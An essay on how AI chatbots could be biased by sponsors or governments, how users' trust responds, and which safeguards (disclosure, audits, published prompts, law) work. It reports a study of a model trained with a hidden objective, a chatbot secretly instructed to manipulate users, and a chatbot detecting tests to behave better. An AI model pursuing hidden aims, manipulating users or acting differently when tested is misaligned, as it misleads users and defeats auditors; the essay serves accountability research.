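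Suppose a customer thinks a new mechanic is equally likely to be honest or dishonest. A dishonest mechanic invents a fault in one job out of ten, and an honest one never does. After ten fair jobs, the customer should be about 74% sure that the mechanic is honest. One invented fault reduces that probability to zero, and no number of later fair jobs can raise it.

Now suppose the customer wonders whether the mechanic is skilled, rather than honest. A skilled mechanic botches one job in ten, and an unskilled one botches one in five. A botched first job lowers the customer's confidence in the mechanic's skill from 50% to 33%, but six good jobs bring it back to 50%. Real customers are less strict about honesty than the customer in this example, since a basically honest person can give in to temptation once.

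Kim and colleagues tested how people respond to the two kinds of accusation. They asked 200 business students to play a manager hiring a tax accountant and showed them a filmed interview. In it, the recruiter mentioned a report that the applicant had once understated a client's income on a tax return. Some students heard that she hadn't known the rules, and others heard that she had done it on purpose. The applicant then either apologised, or denied it and blamed office politics.

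An apology generally worked better than a denial when the job candidate was accused of incompetence. When she was accused of dishonesty, students rated her integrity higher if she denied it, and they were more willing to hire her and give her responsibility. Two other measures, including how much risk they would take with her, didn't show this pattern. The experiment measured trust straight after the interview, so the idea that dishonesty does more lasting damage still rests mainly on the reasoning about evidence.

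### Apologies, denials and proof

An owner accused of selling a chatbot's answers therefore has a reason to deny it, especially if outsiders can't see the system prompt. But in a second experiment, Kim and colleagues later revealed whether the accused person was guilty. Guilty people regained more trust if they had apologised, and innocent people if they had denied the accusation. In *Silence Speaks Volumes* (2007), Ferrin, Kim and colleagues found that saying nothing was a poor response to either kind of accusation, because it neither disputes guilt nor promises improvement.

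Companies may not follow this pattern exactly. Fuoli et al. note that research on corporate crises has generally favoured apologies, while the experiments that favour denial mostly concern individuals.

An owner can also present a lapse in honesty as a lapse in competence, which is the kind people forgive most easily. xAI blamed Grok's "white genocide" replies on an unauthorised change to the prompt. That explanation may be true, but it also made the problem sound like poor supervision.

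To regain trust, a chatbot's owner needs better evidence than a run of good answers. In the survey about modified food, people thought it especially important that producers label the food, that companies pay for any damage, and that a test can detect modified ingredients. The owner could likewise let outsiders test the chatbot for paid influence, which would be harder to fake than an apology.

### When a machine makes a mistake

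People may be less forgiving of machines than of each other. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) describes five studies of how people choose between human forecasts and a statistical model's. In the first, 361 participants used application data to predict how well business students had done on their course. A model made the same predictions more accurately. Some participants saw the results of 15 of the model's forecasts, some saw the results of their own, some saw both, and the rest saw neither. They then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

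Dietvorst and colleagues found that participants who had seen a model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it outperform them. Their explanation is that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

Unlike that model, a chatbot can argue for its answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then had them discuss five of the questions with a chatbot. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations it was always right, right half the time, or always wrong. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant. The researchers told some participants the correct answer after each conversation.

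| Final question | Chatbot's first four answers | Switched to its final answer, with feedback | Switched, without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the participant was unsure about | All right | 95% | 90% |
| | Half right | 80% | 88% |
| | All wrong | 61% | 89% |
| One the participant had confidently got right | All right | 67% | 38% |
| | All wrong | 21% | 48% |

People who received no feedback followed a chatbot that had been wrong four times about as readily as one that had been right, with no significant difference between the two. In the experiment with uncertain final questions, they rated the always-wrong chatbot as incorrect more often than the always-right one, but relied on it just as much.

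Even participants who had received feedback couldn't tell why the chatbot was wrong. Those whose chatbot was always wrong rated two explanations almost equally on seven-point scales, giving honest error an average of 5.7 and a deliberate instruction to mislead 5.9. Users may therefore mistake sponsored bias for honest error and forgive it.

In another experiment, Jones and colleagues gave some participants a human adviser and others GPT-5, and all of them received feedback. When the adviser had been right all four times, 90% switched to the AI's final answer and 51% to the person's. When it had been right only twice, the figures were 55% and 45%. Mistakes reduced the AI's influence much more than the person's, as Dietvorst and colleagues would predict. But an AI that had been wrong half the time was still no less persuasive than a person with the same record.

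These results also give a rough estimate of how much more a wrong answer affects trust than a right one. Before the AI had any record, people switched to its answer 74% of the time on comparable questions. Four right answers raised that rate by 16 percentage points, while two right and two wrong lowered it by 19. If all right answers had equal effects, and so did all wrong ones, each right answer would add 4 points and each wrong one would subtract about 13.5. The groups were small and the calculation is crude, but the result fits Slovic's claim.

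### After a hidden agenda comes out

Learning that someone designed a chatbot to mislead is different from learning that it was wrong. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 Americans ask a chatbot for advice on everyday matters such as managing money. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to steer people towards something harmful, such as high-risk financial decisions. During the conversation, about half the participants saw warnings that named the chatbot's tactics and possible motives. The warnings cut the average shift in beliefs from 15.3 to 3.3 points on a 100-point scale.

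Smith and colleagues then revealed the chatbot's goal to everyone. Participants who had seen no warnings lowered their average rating of the advice's accuracy from 4.9 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale. Their intention to act on at least some of it fell less, from 4.2 to 3.6. Both averages were still near the middle of the scale after participants learned that the chatbot had been working against them.

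Some of the advice may have been sound, since a manipulative adviser can mix useful tips with harmful ones. The result also reflects what people intended to do, not what they did. But it resembles the book experiment, in which most people who had kept a sponsored book still wanted it after learning the truth.

### What people say and what they do

Surveys taken when ads first appeared in ChatGPT also show a gap between trust and use. Search Engine Journal's *Trust In AI Search Could Drop With Ads, Survey Shows* (2026) reports an Ipsos survey of 1,085 US adults, published that February. In it, 63% agreed that ads in AI search results would lower their trust, including only 27% who agreed strongly, while 24% disagreed. In the same month, Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* (2026) reported a poll of 409 people in the US, the UK and Canada who used AI tools of this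 kind. It found that 83% said they would keep using free versions with ads, and 6% said they would pay to avoid them.

The two findings don't conflict. The two shares add up to 146%, so if the same people had answered both questions, at least 46% would have said they would trust the results less and keep using them. But the surveys used different samples, and Forrester didn't weight its poll to match the population. Both surveys also asked people to predict their own behaviour.

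More than a billion people were using ChatGPT in August 2026, six months after the ads began, so many evidently stayed. The number might have been higher without ads. The ads were also separate from the answers, so continued use is poor evidence of what people would do if they learned that companies could pay to influence the answers.

Grok survived more serious scandals in 2025, and xAI was still releasing new versions a year later. Its survival is weak evidence that people trust it, because Grok is part of X, where they can come across its answers without choosing to consult it.

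### Four paths after exposure

Trust in an AI system could collapse, decline slowly, split along political lines, or fall while people keep relying on the system. The pattern could also differ between groups of users.

Trust can collapse only if users can see the harm, know whom to blame and have somewhere else to go, as Arthur Andersen's clients did. Trust in ChatGPT and Grok has not collapsed. In the AI experiments, trust came closest to collapse when participants had caught a chatbot being wrong four times in a row. When it then disputed an answer they were sure of, 21% switched, not significantly more than would be expected by chance. But participants had learned the right answer within minutes each time, which rarely happens with advice about careers or loans.

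There is a little evidence that trust declines slowly. In the eight-week field experiment on secret persuasion, people with the persuasive chatbot ended up slightly less willing to keep using it than other users were. Exposure to bad advice may not be enough to start a decline. Among people who received no feedback, Jones and colleagues found no steady fall in reliance over the first four conversations, even when the chatbot was always wrong. Trust probably declines only if users can recognise at least an occasional mistake.

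Trust in some US agencies has already split along political lines, and the survey about modified food suggests how the same could happen to trust in a chatbot. Someone who thinks the media are biased may see Musk's changes to Grok as a correction, while someone who trusts the media may see them as tampering. Learning about the changes could therefore make Grok more credible to one group and less credible to the other. Americans don't seem fully divided about AI yet, since both Republicans and Democrats judged that nearly all the models in one large comparison leaned left.

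The best-supported outcome is that people keep relying on AI systems without trusting them much, as happened with rating agencies. People in the surveys expected to keep using chatbots with ads, and Smith and colleagues' participants lowered their opinion of the advice more than their intention to follow it. Forrester expects ChatGPT's heaviest users to stay because they have built their work around it. An owner whose users stay can lose much of their trust without losing much revenue, so their distrust puts little pressure on it to change.

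### Whether one scandal spreads

Smith and colleagues also measured trust in AI assistants in general, before the conversation and after revealing the chatbot's goal. Among participants who had seen no warnings, agreement that AI assistants are honest about their aims fell from 5.0 to 4.5, and agreement that they give useful and competent advice fell from 5.3 to 5.0. These drops are smaller than the one-point drop in the advice's accuracy rating, but they suggest that learning one chatbot's goal also lowered participants' trust in chatbots that had done nothing wrong.

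No group in the experiment talked to an honest chatbot, so some of the fall in trust may have come from answering questions about manipulation. Participants also rated AI assistants in general, not one company's assistant. A real user who learned that one company had sold influence over its assistant's answers might trust a rival more by comparison.

Anthropic tried to win over such users in February 2026 with Super Bowl advertisements that used the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." According to Forrester, people responded to them more warmly than to OpenAI's. But Forrester also argues that because OpenAI changed its mind about advertising, people have little reason to believe that Anthropic won't do the same.

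If users assume AI companies are all alike, one company's broken promise makes them trust every company's promises less. That would be unfair to the honest companies. It would also protect the company that broke its promise, because users who think all chatbots are equally corrupt have no reason to switch.

### The cost of distrusting everything

People can also distrust AI too much. Dietvorst and colleagues cite an analysis of 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour, in which algorithms were about 10% more accurate than people on average. Someone who rejects a good algorithm after one mistake may therefore get worse predictions. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that people relied on AI inappropriately when their trust was very low or very high.

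Suppose someone has 100 questions and would get 60% of them right alone. A chatbot gets 90% right on 90 ordinary questions but only 30% right on the other ten, where sponsors have paid to influence it. The person would get 84 right by accepting every answer, 60 by ignoring the chatbot, and 87 by ignoring it only on the ten sponsored questions. Compared with that last approach, someone who never trusts the chatbot gets 27 fewer right and someone who always trusts it gets three fewer, though those three could matter more if they concern a mortgage.

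People can use a chatbot more without using it well. *Adjust for Trust* proposes that an assistant notice when a user's trust is too low and give extra information supporting its recommendation. A chatbot corrupted by commercial or political pressure could use the same method to overcome suspicion that it deserved. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Letting people make small changes can help them accept a good forecast, but it could also reassure them about a biased one.

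In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people's reliance followed accuracy much more closely when they learned the right answers. A traveller can get such feedback by checking a flight's price on another site. Someone who took a chatbot's advice to change careers may never get it, and so may not learn whether to trust the chatbot on that subject.

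## What keeps an adviser independent?

People can't keep an adviser honest by judging its results if they never learn how their other choices would have turned out, so something else has to make bias unprofitable. In the inequality for when bias is profitable, a safeguard can reduce the gain from bias, raise the chance of exposure, or increase the loss from exposure.

### Disclosing the conflict

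Telling people about an adviser's conflict of interest can make the advice worse, as *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found in the best-known experiment on disclosure. Disclosure is nevertheless the usual remedy, meant to let people allow for the conflict. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah) points out that almost every policy on conflicts of interest includes it.

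The researchers assigned 147 students to be estimators or advisers. Estimators guessed the value of the coins in six jars, which they saw for about ten seconds from three feet away. Advisers examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and suggested a value to an estimator. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, while others earned more when it was too high. Some estimators advised by the second group saw a note about this incentive in large type below the suggestion.

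The full results are in Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*:

| Average | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
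| Error in the guess | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4, but the gap between those suggestions and the estimators' guesses grew by only about $2.50. The estimators therefore made larger errors and earned about a fifth less, though the fall in earnings narrowly missed statistical significance.

Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why advisers exaggerated more. An adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice can inflate it to compensate, and disclosure may ease the adviser's guilt because the listener has been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examines both explanations further.

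In the coin experiment, people tended to underestimate what was in the jars, so inflated advice sometimes brought them closer to the truth. Cain describes a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the prices of four houses from detailed information and kept the same adviser throughout. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000, those with an undisclosed conflict of interest $236,000, and those who disclosed it $255,000. This time estimators discounted the conflicted advice significantly, but disclosure affected each side's earnings much as it had in the coin experiment.

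In other experiments, disclosure helped. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang (2009) found that it reduced bias when people could pay to penalise their adviser. Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, and those who would have to disclose it were more likely to refuse.

In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) reply that many of the encouraging experiments made it unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying on purpose. A doctor's bias is harder to see, and the doctor may not notice it either. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy returned to coin jars but gave advisers reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

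Disclosure can lead a chatbot to exaggerate even without a guilty conscience. If users discount labelled recommendations, an owner that tunes the chatbot to maximise sales will tend to end up with more forceful wording. The label also protects the owner from a scandal over hidden advertising.

A "Sponsored" label had no clear effect in the book experiment, but reading a chatbot's actual instructions halved its persuasive effect in the British experiment. A useful disclosure would therefore state who paid and what the chatbot had to do in return. Sah and Loewenstein's result suggests that requiring this might also lead an owner to turn down a deal they would be embarrassed to disclose.

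### Separating sales from advice

Newspapers that sell advertising have traditionally kept their sales staff away from their editors. Jonathan Reuter and Eric Zitzewitz (2006) studied recommendations of investment funds to test whether this separation works. Three American personal finance magazines were more likely to recommend funds whose companies had advertised with them. The researchers found no such link in two national newspapers. Bias towards clients also fell substantially at the investment banks that signed the 2003 settlement, and a similar separation probably helped.

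Regulators also separated auditing from consulting at accounting firms, many of which were earning more from consulting than from auditing by 2000. An auditor who wants to sell consulting to a client has a reason to overlook problems in the client's accounts.

OpenAI says it keeps ads separate from ChatGPT's answers. The University of Sydney's *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (2026) argues that voluntary promises like this are unlikely to hold once advertising becomes central to the business, because social media companies made similar promises and weakened them under commercial pressure.

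Outsiders can check whether ads are labeled and kept outside the answer, and can compare answers on plans with and without ads. But they can't see whether the sales department asks for changes to the model, or whether the people who train it have advertising revenue targets.

The separation can also fail without anyone from sales talking to an engineer. Suppose a company tests two versions of its model and keeps the one that brings in more revenue. If that version earns more because it describes products more favorably, advertising has influenced the answers without any advertiser asking. A strict separation would therefore bar the company from using advertising revenue to choose which model to release. An auditor with access to internal records could check this, along with who can edit the system prompt and whether the model's input ever includes advertisers' names.

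### Changing who pays

If users pay for a chatbot, its owner has less to gain from sponsors. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) notes that advertising usually provides 80–90% of Google's revenue, and argues that Google's search engine now serves the company better than it serves users. According to the essay, AI companies that depend on subscriptions may have to earn trust, but they might not make enough money from subscriptions.

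Subscriptions leave out people who can't afford them, who may also be the least able to recover from a bad recommendation. A company can collect subscriptions and still sell influence over its advice. Cable television carried advertising even though viewers paid for the service.

Subscriptions don't remove political pressure either, because a government can threaten a company that lives on subscriptions as easily as one that sells ads.

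Public funding could remove the need for advertising and subscriptions. Switzerland's universities and its national supercomputing centre developed Apertus, an open-source model with no ads. The University of Sydney article suggests that a public option could exist alongside commercial chatbots, as public broadcasters do alongside commercial ones. But a government that pays for an adviser can threaten its budget or dismiss its director, as some governments have done with statistical offices. Funding fixed by law for many years would help, as would board members whom ministers can't easily remove.

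Non-profit control is a weaker protection than it sounds. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015. After a reorganisation in October 2025, its non-profit foundation held about a quarter of the company and kept the power to appoint the company's board. Less than four months later, ChatGPT began showing ads. A non-profit owner doesn't have to maximise profit, but it still has to pay for computers and may accept advertising as a way to do so.

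### Publishing the instructions

Several companies publish some of the instructions they give their models. Anthropic and xAI have published system prompts, and OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. xAI's published prompts helped outsiders test the changes to Grok in July 2025. Publishing rules also makes it easier to prove that a company has broken a promise.

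But a system prompt can't reveal tendencies that come from training. Suppose a developer rewards a model thousands of times for replies that recommend firm mattresses. Each reward slightly changes the model's weights, and the preference ends up spread across billions of numbers. The developer can publish the model's genuine, complete system prompt, which only tells it to be helpful, and the model will still favour firm mattresses.

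Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams to work out what it was. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only question the model and read its answers, did not. One experiment with four teams is too small to establish a success rate, but it suggests that access to training data helps an investigator much more than another published prompt would.

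Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three American campaign groups, point out that post-training always involves choices, so investigators have no untouched version of a chatbot to compare with the finished product. A company could instead publish a record of those choices, showing which replies it rewarded, who asked for each change and when. Outsiders would still have to trust that the record was accurate unless an auditor could compare it with the company's own files.

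### Testing from outside

Testing an AI system's answers can reveal bias whatever its source. The tester asks pairs of questions that are identical except for one feature, such as the date, the plan the user pays for, or the politician named. If the answers differ consistently, that feature probably affects them.

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a chatbot has started to favour companies that advertise with it. In March, before the campaign starts, the tester asks for recommendations on a range of products and counts how often the answer favours a future sponsor. In June the tester repeats the questions. If the true rate has risen from 20% to 30%, the number of questions needed in each round is roughly:

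n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the old rate and p₂ is the new one. The number 7.84 gives the tester an 80% chance of detecting a real change and a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The answer is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 290 questions per round. Smaller changes need many more:

| Change in sponsored recommendations | Questions needed in each round |
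|---|---|
| 20% to 30% | about 290 |
| 20% to 25% | about 1,090 |
| 20% to 22% | about 6,500 |

An owner can therefore make detection much harder by keeping the bias small. But even 6,500 questions would be cheap to ask with software.

Suppose the tester asks 300 questions and the number of sponsored recommendations rises from 60 to 90. If nothing had changed, a difference this large would occur by chance about once in 200 tests. The tester can learn more by comparing the two answers to each question. For example, 45 answers might have switched to a sponsor and 15 away from one. Without a real change, the two numbers should be about equal, and a split this uneven would occur less than once in 5,000 tests.

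A test for bias toward sponsors should ask about many products, because asking about one mattress 300 times shows only how the chatbot answers that question. Each question should start a new conversation with no saved memories. The tester should also keep dated copies of the answers, since companies update their models and older versions may become unavailable. Anyone who tests 20 sponsors separately at the usual 5% significance threshold should expect about one false alarm, even if the chatbot is fair.

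A rise doesn't prove that money caused it, because the sponsor may have cut its prices or improved its beds. The tester can check by following similar companies that don't advertise, or by asking the same questions on a plan without ads. Neither comparison would detect a bias that was already there in March.

An owner could also try to detect when its chatbot is being tested. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them, and a chatbot could similarly behave better for accounts that ask hundreds of shopping questions. To avoid detection, testers can spread their questions over many ordinary-looking accounts or ask volunteers to share real conversations. Those conversations would also show how the chatbot treats users it has stored information about.

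### A duty of loyalty

Doctors and lawyers are fiduciaries, so the law requires them to put their clients' interests first. In 2016 the law professor Jack Balkin proposed treating some online companies as "information fiduciaries". He argued that because these companies collect personal data and invite people's trust, they should owe users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty.

Balkin was writing mainly about companies like Facebook and Google, but his idea fits chatbots better, because people ask them directly for advice. A user who sued over a chatbot's recommendation of a sponsored mattress might only need to show that the company had put the sponsor first, not that the chatbot had lied.

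Lina Khan and David Pozen (2019) objected that company directors already owe duties to shareholders, whose interests conflict with users' if the business depends on exploiting users' attention and data. They also feared that calling powerful companies fiduciaries would make them look trustworthy and distract from stronger remedies, such as breaking them up. Balkin replied that directors have to obey the law even when it costs shareholders money, so a legal duty to users would come first.

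Balkin is probably right about which duty would prevail in court. But as Khan and Pozen point out, in practice a company that earns more by being disloyal will keep testing the limits of a vague duty, and someone will have to keep catching it. The duty would be easier to enforce if the company's chatbot earned nothing from sponsors.

### Deception law and AI advertising in the United States

American law already forbids businesses to deceive consumers, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. Fenwick's *FTC Outlines Five Don'ts for AI Chatbots* describes earlier guidance that companies shouldn't put ads in a chat without clearly identifying them as paid content. A company that secretly sold its chatbot's recommendations while promising independent answers would therefore take a serious legal risk.

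In July 2026 the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement on AI companies that distort answers for undisclosed ideological reasons. The FTC argues that people expect a chatbot to aim for accuracy, so a company deceives them if it secretly gives the chatbot another aim. Inside Privacy (2026) explains that honest errors wouldn't normally count as deception, and that a company could protect itself with a prominent disclosure but not with one buried in its terms of service. The statement is not a rule and creates no new obligations by itself, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit points out. The FTC doesn't appear to have issued a final version by early December.

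The proposal's examples include a company that changes its answers in response to political pressure. A company that quietly moved its chatbot to the right to please the Trump administration would fit. But the president appoints the FTC's leaders, and the proposal came from a presidential order, so the agency seems unlikely to bring that case.

Public Knowledge and its partners want the FTC to withdraw the statement. They accept that the agency can punish specific false claims that cost consumers money, but argue that judging whether answers were accurate enough would make it an arbiter of truth. They compare this to an agency ordering newspapers to change editorial practices or carry a disclaimer. They also note that the examples single out "equity" as a suspect aim, and that a future commission could use the same power against answers about vaccines or the climate.

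A narrower proposal avoids most of this problem because it concerns payments. The *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representative Seth Magaziner, would require AI products with more than 50,000 monthly users to disclose when a commercial deal had influenced an answer, including by changing a ranking or leaving something out. They would also have to disclose when a sponsor had supplied the system prompt or paid for training data.

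Users could ask whether any answer in a conversation was subject to such a deal, and companies couldn't instruct a chatbot to deny it. Injured users could sue for their losses or up to $1,000 per violation, whichever was greater, and courts could triple the award if the company had acted knowingly. If a hidden deal injured a million people, the company could owe $1 billion before any tripling.

The bill has gaps. Companies would have to keep a register of their deals, but they wouldn't have to publish it. The definition of sponsored content covers deals with third parties, so a company could still favour its own products. The bill also wouldn't clearly cover a government's threat, since it defines a commercial arrangement as an exchange. It will have no legal force unless Congress passes it.

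State laws mostly address other problems. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that companion bot laws focus on telling people they are talking to an AI, protecting children, responding to crises, and stopping chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. Pennsylvania's new law requires labels on misleading ads made with AI, with fines of up to $3,000 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Pennsylvania AI ads law*), but this is a different problem from advertising within an AI's answers. McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reports that technology companies have also tried to write state safety rules that exempt some of their main products.

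### Rules in the European Union

The European Union has gone further in giving outsiders access. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI had until the end of November to comply, according to *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026).

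Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that ChatGPT's search function now needs risk assessments, independent audits and transparency reports, and that OpenAI must provide access to data. The Digital Services Act (DSA) also requires very large search engines that show ads to keep a public archive of the ads and who paid for them. Testers could use such an archive to choose which companies to include in an audit. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

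These duties don't forbid biased answers, and of ChatGPT's functions, they cover only search. EU consumer law also bans search results that hide paid placement, a ban that could plausibly apply to a chatbot's product recommendations. The Commission planned to propose a further law, the Digital Fairness Act, in the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament's *Digital Fairness Act* lists deceptive design and personalised practices that exploit people's vulnerabilities among the planned law's targets.

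### What users can do

Users can protect themselves in some cases. Asking for a comparison table nearly eliminated sponsored recommendations in one test. Users can also check a price on another site, put the same question to a rival company's chatbot, or delete saved memories they don't recognise.

But consumers accept AI answers without checking them more than 90% of the time, according to the FTC's proposal, as reported by Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2026). This is often sensible, because someone who checked every answer would save little time by asking.

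Careful users mostly protect only themselves. They help others more when they give testers dated copies of their conversations, because hundreds of answers can reveal a pattern that one person can't see.

### Which safeguards matter most

The chance of exposure has more room to rise than the cost of exposure. In the earlier example with a 1% chance of exposure, bias pays if it adds more than 1.8% to profit when exposure costs a fifth of profit, and more than 9% when exposure costs all of it. If exposure still cost a fifth but yearly tests had an 80% chance of exposing the bias, the bias would have to add more than 144% to profit to pay. That figure assumes that people hear about the results and believe them.

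This suggests the following ranking, though nobody has measured these effects in chatbots:

| Safeguard, strongest first | Chance of exposure | Cost of exposure | Weakness under political pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing, with access to company data | Raises it a lot | Little direct effect | A government can defund testers or deny them access |
| Legal duties that users can enforce | Raises it, because courts can demand documents | Raises it a lot | Officials choose whom to investigate |
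| Separation that auditors check | Raises it somewhat | Raises it if the company has promised separation | A minister can go straight to the chief executive |
| Published instructions | Raises it for prompts, but not for training | Makes a broken promise easier to prove | A threat may never appear in the instructions |
| Checks by users | Raises it a little | Little effect | Users can't see threats |
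| Labels on paid answers | Little effect on hidden deals | Lowers it for labelled deals | Labels cover payments, not threats |
| Changing who pays | Little effect | Little effect | Public funding gives the government more control |

Changing who pays for an AI adviser reduces the gain from bias. This could be the best protection against sponsors, since a company with nothing to sell them has no hidden deals to expose.

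Political pressure changes the ranking of safeguards because the government may control some of them. A regulator that can punish a company for hidden advertising in its chatbot can also punish it when the chatbot criticises a minister, and memo M-26-04 already lets agencies ask vendors for system prompts and bias tests. The most useful safeguards against a government are those it can't easily control or punish, such as courts, foreign regulators, testers with their own funding or, as in Argentina, politicians with legal immunity.

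Companies could help by publishing every official request to change their chatbots' answers, as some already do with requests to remove content. This would make threats politically riskier, at least where voters object to them. A company that fears retaliation may prefer to say nothing, so the record would be more reliable if publication were required by law and enforced by a court rather than a minister.
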